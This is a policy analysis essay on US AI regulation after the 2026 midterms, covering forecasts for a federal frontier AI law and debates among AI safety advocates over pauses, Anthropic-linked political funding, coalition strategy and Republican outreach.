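Hashim made the boldest forecast the morning after the election. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act. It would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and its preemption would be narrower. He argued that four Republican senators would be easier to win over after such a heavy defeat, and that Trump, angry at the advisers who had led him to that defeat, might sign the bill.

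The final count supports his arithmetic, since Democrats ended up with 56 senators. The rest of the forecast is less certain. He expects Congress to quickly go much further than its main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which does not require approval before release. Congress has been slow even with bills that have support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

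Republican senators also have to expect that Trump will oppose them. Democrats found it hard to support the Clarity Act, the cryptocurrency bill tied to Trump, and Republicans may find it just as hard to support a bill identified with the Democrats. If Trump vetoes the bill, the number of Republican votes needed in the Senate rises from four to 11.

Rijo, by contrast, thinks that Congress will not create a new federal system and that state regulation will survive and probably expand. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects state laws to keep varying but thinks a federal standard is possible. Both could happen, because even the FRONTIER Act would leave most kinds of state AI law in place.

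Newton doubts Congress itself. After 2018 it spent about four years holding angry hearings on social media and produced almost nothing except a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. Newton blames this partly on the lack of an agreed goal. Juries and state attorneys general did more, and the attorneys general won a settlement of about $17 billion from Meta. Democrats' AI proposals are similarly scattered, ranging from electricity bills to a ban on superintelligence. On catastrophic risk, though, Congress has a detailed text with sponsors from both parties, a better starting point than it had on social media.

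Mills thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, mainly because a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Hearings and draft bills would matter more in a crisis because Congress would have something ready to pass. Without a crisis, a revised FRONTIER Act attached to the annual defense bill looks more plausible than the separate, stricter law that Hashim describes. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so that route would probably take most of 2027.

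States are moving ahead without a federal law. Trahan wrote that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier AI companies, and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Each new state law gives the industry another reason to want a federal law and gives Democrats more to lose by agreeing to preemption.

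## How AI safety advocates disagree about what to do next

A week after the election, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, that people who worry about severe risks from AI are divided. Some want to persuade every developer to stop making its systems more capable, while others want the developers they consider most responsible to stay ahead of the rest. This division affects election strategy because Anthropic, which presents itself as the most responsible developer, is Public First's best-known donor. Advocates also disagree about whether to join forces with people who dislike AI for other reasons and whether to keep courting Republicans.

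### Stop, or stay in the lead

The blogger Scott Alexander set off the latest argument three days before the vote with *Against SURA* (2026). He sorts the available strategies into two. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is the fallback if governments never agree to one. Under Plan C, companies that take safety seriously build up a lead over less careful rivals. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they stop together and use the lead to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Alexander wants them to stop that late so that researchers can study, and get help from, the most advanced systems. The companies release the result just before their rivals catch up, so a two-month lead gives them two months of work.

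Alexander still prefers Plan A. He argues against a third position, which he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, careful companies must stop even if their rivals continue, their employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if China does not. He thinks this gives up Plan C for little or no improvement in the odds of Plan A, because if only the careful companies stop, a careless one will build the dangerous system first.

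Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that a global pause may well fail and that the world needs a fallback. But he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also doubts that calls to stop do much damage to Plan C. He thinks extreme calls might, but he expects reasonable ones to help both plans. He points out that companies racing ahead use up time that everyone needs.

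In another reply, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) changes the proposal. He suggests that one leading company stop its capability research and announce the pause. It would move the researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resume training if nobody else paused. This answers Alexander's main objection, since a company that got no response would lose some time but stay in the race. Irving also thinks a promise to stop if others do is harder to get than it looks, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. His own plan has a milder version of the same problem, because the company that paused would have to judge whether others had really followed, while its investors would hope they had not.

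Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues that the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Buterin asks whether the world would be better if everyone followed the same rule. A Chinese laboratory that trusted itself more than Anthropic could also decide to race, and the rule would then have caused the race it was meant to manage. Alexander's essay partly answers this by applying Plan C only after attempts to stop the race have failed, when the lead provides the only time left to prepare. But companies have to build that lead years earlier, while a pause is still possible, so they can't really treat Plan C as a last resort.

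Plan C also depends on how long the lead is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to lead by less than a month. The critic also lists points in the company's favor, including that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The evaluation group METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before October 2025, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), the report caused something close to panic among safety researchers. It strengthens the case for stopping now, but a Plan C supporter could reply that Anthropic will get more research done in a month's lead than it used to.

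The best recent test of quitting in public is the case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic on September 9 and said AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days, although the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the same time. Mowshowitz considers it obvious that such resignations work, and they do at least get attention. But six weeks later, hardly any voters named AI as their most important issue.

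#### What the dispute means for legislation

Most of this argument is about what companies should do without a law. If Congress required every American developer to pass the same safety tests, no company would lose ground to an American rival by complying, so both camps could support the requirement. They disagree about laws that would stop American companies while foreign ones continued. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, for example, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement. Anyone relying on Plan C would want to know what China would do during such a ban.

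Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks many of her colleagues worry far too much about overregulating AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that badly designed rules would mostly just slow AI down. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would start again if the technology turned out to be worth having. Her argument is strong if AI might kill everyone, but weaker for a legislator who doubts that. It also doesn't address a ban that only one country obeys.

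### Money from an AI company

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations that have warned about advanced AI for years.

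The statement does not specify which regulation it refers to, and the signers probably disagree about that. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading figure in a movement to speed up AI. Those two may think Anthropic wants too many rules, while Soares is more likely to think it wants too few. The safety advocate Mikhail Samin had earlier complained that Anthropic lobbied against regulation and for the most part did not support SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, but the company did give the weakened version cautious support.

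These complaints are consistent if Anthropic wants rules, but only ones that cost it little. A law that requires a published safety plan adds little expense for a company that already publishes one. The fines don't threaten it either. Hashim and colleagues reported that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a violation of California's law, about every 16 minutes.

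However, the recent laws put their heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size and spare most start-ups, so they seem poorly suited to keeping out new competitors. Anthropic would also be in the most heavily regulated group under the FRONTIER Act. The positions of candidates whom Public First supported can also help test whether the aim is to limit competition.

| Candidate | Position on AI | Likely effect on Anthropic |
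|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener (D), California | Safety tests, outside audits, a "kill switch" and a limit on computing power for AI research and training | Would restrict its main business |
| Alex Bores (D), New York | Federal rules on AI development, chatbots and data centers | Would add duties |
| Colin Allred (D), Texas | A federal framework that leaves state laws in place | Would keep its duties under California and New York law |
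| Carlos De La Cruz (R), Texas | Tighter export controls on chips and better security at AI labs | Would hold back Chinese rivals but raise its security costs |
| Alex Mealer (R), Texas | National rules that override state laws considered too burdensome | Would probably remove some duties |

This doesn't look like a list that a company would draw up to protect itself. Wiener called for the limit on computing power only after he won, so his donors may not have expected it, but he had wanted audits and a kill switch since 2024. Anthropic could still be protecting itself, because a company can support strict candidates in public and then ask for softer wording once a bill reaches committee. The lobbying over the text of next year's bills will be better evidence of its motives than the campaign spending.

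#### The defense

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe and a careful one can still succeed commercially. The spokesperson was responding to criticism of the company as a whole, not of its political donations specifically. On the donations, Anthropic can point to its ban on using the grant in federal elections, and Brad Carson points to Public First's other donors.

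Carson's point would be more convincing if the network's nonprofit named those donors. Naming them would answer much of the criticism, though some donors might then stop giving.

The main argument for taking the money is that the other side had so much. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's founders underestimated how many AI workers, at OpenAI as well as Anthropic, would donate to oppose them. These workers know the technology and can afford large gifts, and some give because they want the government to restrain their employers. A movement that refused their money would lose many of its most committed donors.

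One argument against a movement funded by Anthropic employees is that it may struggle to criticize the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. If they are right, groups that depend on its staff for money may find it hard to support a law that stops its research. Employees who own shares could lose money from such a law, even if they sincerely want regulation. Anthropic's stock sale, which raised more than $81 billion, will probably worsen this problem, since employees will have more money to give and more of it will come from the company's success.

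AI money also gives opponents of regulation an argument. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of online posts after Coxon's resignation accusing safety advocates of running a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups are themselves promoting this story, although he agrees that well-funded advocates deserve skepticism too. The MisAnthropic Statement makes the accusation harder to believe, because a campaign run for Anthropic's benefit would be unlikely to denounce the company just before its stock sale.

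### Whether to join the wider backlash

The Future of Life Institute has chosen a broad alliance. Two days after the vote, its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, wrote in *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026) that voters in "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He accused AI companies of selling companions to children, replacing workers and forcing data centers on communities. The institute's stated purpose includes preventing extreme, large-scale risks, but Kleinman's statement does not mention disasters.

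Kleinman also said voters had punished candidates who took money from Silicon Valley. The claim is awkward for a movement whose largest election network relies on AI workers, and it is incomplete, since Wiener won with a great deal of Silicon Valley money. Democrats did win in conservative states after attacking data centers, but the national swing explains most of those wins.

Brian Merchant (2026), a journalist who writes critically about the technology industry, makes a fuller case for uniting the opposition in *A generative election*. He argues that voters understand how economic inequality, data centers and billionaires' campaign spending are connected, and that experts who treat these as separate subjects condescend to them. His best example is Los Angeles, where Jimmy Gomez lost to a challenger from the left who criticized him for accepting help from Leading the Future. Merchant thinks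 anger about AI was part of a larger anger about who benefits from the economy, though he doesn't claim that AI was what most voters cared about.

This is a plausible description of voters, but it is less useful for writing a law. In *The United States midterms come for AI*, Bryan Alexander (2026) separates opposition to data centers from dislike of AI because people can have different reasons for each. Someone might fear that AI will take jobs and also object to a data center because it harms the local environment. A cleaner data center would address only the second concern.

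Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to combine these concerns in one bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban new data centers until Congress made AI safe, shared its economic gains and stopped it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called the bill poorly thought out. The bill gives people with different worries a reason to support the same measure, but the ban would last until Congress had dealt with all of those worries. Companies could also keep training models in existing data centers or abroad.

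#### The cost of a broad alliance

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *the flood* that a broad alliance is very good at blocking things and bad at making deals. Child safety groups, labor unions and populists helped stop Republicans from overriding state AI laws. In his view, most of them would never accept preemption of state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier AI, because those rules wouldn't help children or workers and preemption might cancel state laws that do. He thinks the alliance strategy hurt the proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, whose potential supporters may have taken the advocates' opposition as a reason to stay away.

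Advocates had argued about such a bargain before. Leicht and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, had pressed the question of a preemption deal in 2025, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued against one. In June 2026, Hashim reported that Leicht favored the Obernolte–Trahan draft because it would start building the federal offices that any serious regulation needs. Waiting for a Democratic Congress would take longer. The advocates who preferred to wait got a Democratic Congress, with larger majorities than almost anyone had predicted, but they have lost at least six months and still have no federal law.

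One worry about a mass movement is how its members might behave. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack that some members of the public celebrated and safety insiders condemned. The man involved had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by the protest group PauseAI, which said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence. Grace thinks fears about involving the public are exaggerated. The election mostly supports her view, since people angry about data centers collected signatures and voted. Leicht's narrower concern remains, because even a peaceful movement can want something different from what its leaders are negotiating.

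Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, worries that the backlash has no agreed aim. Newton points out that even if the United States organized a global pause, someone would still have to decide how development could safely resume. "Make AI safe" can mean protecting a lonely teenager from a chatbot or preventing the design of a new biological weapon, and one law is unlikely to do both.

Advocates can combine the two approaches if they keep the requests separate. A group could support a town that wants to refuse a data center, and work with the same people against preemption of state laws, while asking Congress for a bill that covers only frontier models. If Republicans offer that bill in exchange for preemption, the group has to choose between its allies and its main goal. It would do well to tell its allies beforehand which it would choose.

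### Republicans in a Democratic year

About a third of the money that Public First's nonprofit gave to super PACs went to its Republican arm. That spending produced few new members of Congress. The group spent about $3.3 million on De La Cruz, Rhett Marques and Scott Singer, three of its most expensive Republicans, and all three lost. Tomorrow Together, which chose its candidates late and backed only Democrats, won every race it entered.

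Republicans would still have been needed even if the record had been better. Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate, so Hashim's argument after the election that the size of the Democratic majorities reduces the need for compromise is fully true only of the House. The remaining Republican senators come mostly from states where their party is strong, so they may fear a primary challenge more than a Democratic opponent.

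Republican support might also protect the advocates. In December 2025, Leicht argued in *the devil you know* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, could attack them so freely because the party had no senators identified with AI safety, so nobody important took offense. If Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or mental health, powerful Republicans would have objected. This is a reason to court Republicans and to stay on good terms with the groups that care about jobs and children.

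Some signs suggest the effort is worth continuing. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and even Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting him, according to Hashim and Irwin. Tim Estes, who chairs the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, signed the MisAnthropic Statement. His group had spent money on Republican Senate candidates while safety groups were helping Democrats in the same election.

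The larger danger is that AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause. Bryan Alexander expects that Republicans may oppose the new majority's proposals and that the parties could divide over AI as they have over other subjects. A bill could then lose the votes of senators who would have liked its contents. Public First's spending on Republicans who lost may have helped prevent this by showing the party that supporters of regulation would help its candidates too. But $3.3 million is a lot to spend on a gesture, and nobody can measure its effect yet.

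Democrats are not a dependable substitute. Irwin and colleagues describe several groups within the party. Progressives want moratoriums and worker protections, while business-friendly members prefer milder versions of the same ideas. Others would start with measures that almost everyone accepts, such as disclosure rules copied from the states. Only one group focuses on the safety organizations' own requests, including independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports. A party insider told them, "There is no plan." Safety groups that worked only with Democrats would still have to compete with the moratorium and tax proposals for the leadership's attention.

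### Plans for 2027 and 2028

By early December, neither Public First nor Leading the Future had published a budget or a list of targets for 2028. Public First's clearest commitment is the $15 million project it announced in July to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, which suggests it plans to keep working with both parties. Leading the Future has said it will keep backing candidates who favor a national framework, and it has about $20 million left.

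In October, Hashim predicted that Leading the Future and its remaining donors would return with a new plan that was "likely much more partisan". He thinks the network repeated the cryptocurrency industry's mistake of attracting donors from both parties and then offending some of them with partisan spending. A network that worked openly for Republicans would avoid that problem but have less influence over a Congress that Democrats control.

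If the industry began funding only Republicans, Public First would come under pressure too. Its Democratic donors might ask why their money should also go to Republicans, and its Republican candidates would have to explain why they were accepting help from the industry's opponents. Public First would then have to decide how much it values a few Republican votes in the Senate.

The advocates' demands for 2027 are clearer than their campaign plans. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock sale and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was among the speakers. Other groups will concentrate on audits and testing in the revised FRONTIER Act. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge whether Democrats did anything about AI that affected voters' daily lives. If so, a law that prevented a disaster without voters noticing might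 win its sponsors fewer votes than one that lowered electricity bills.
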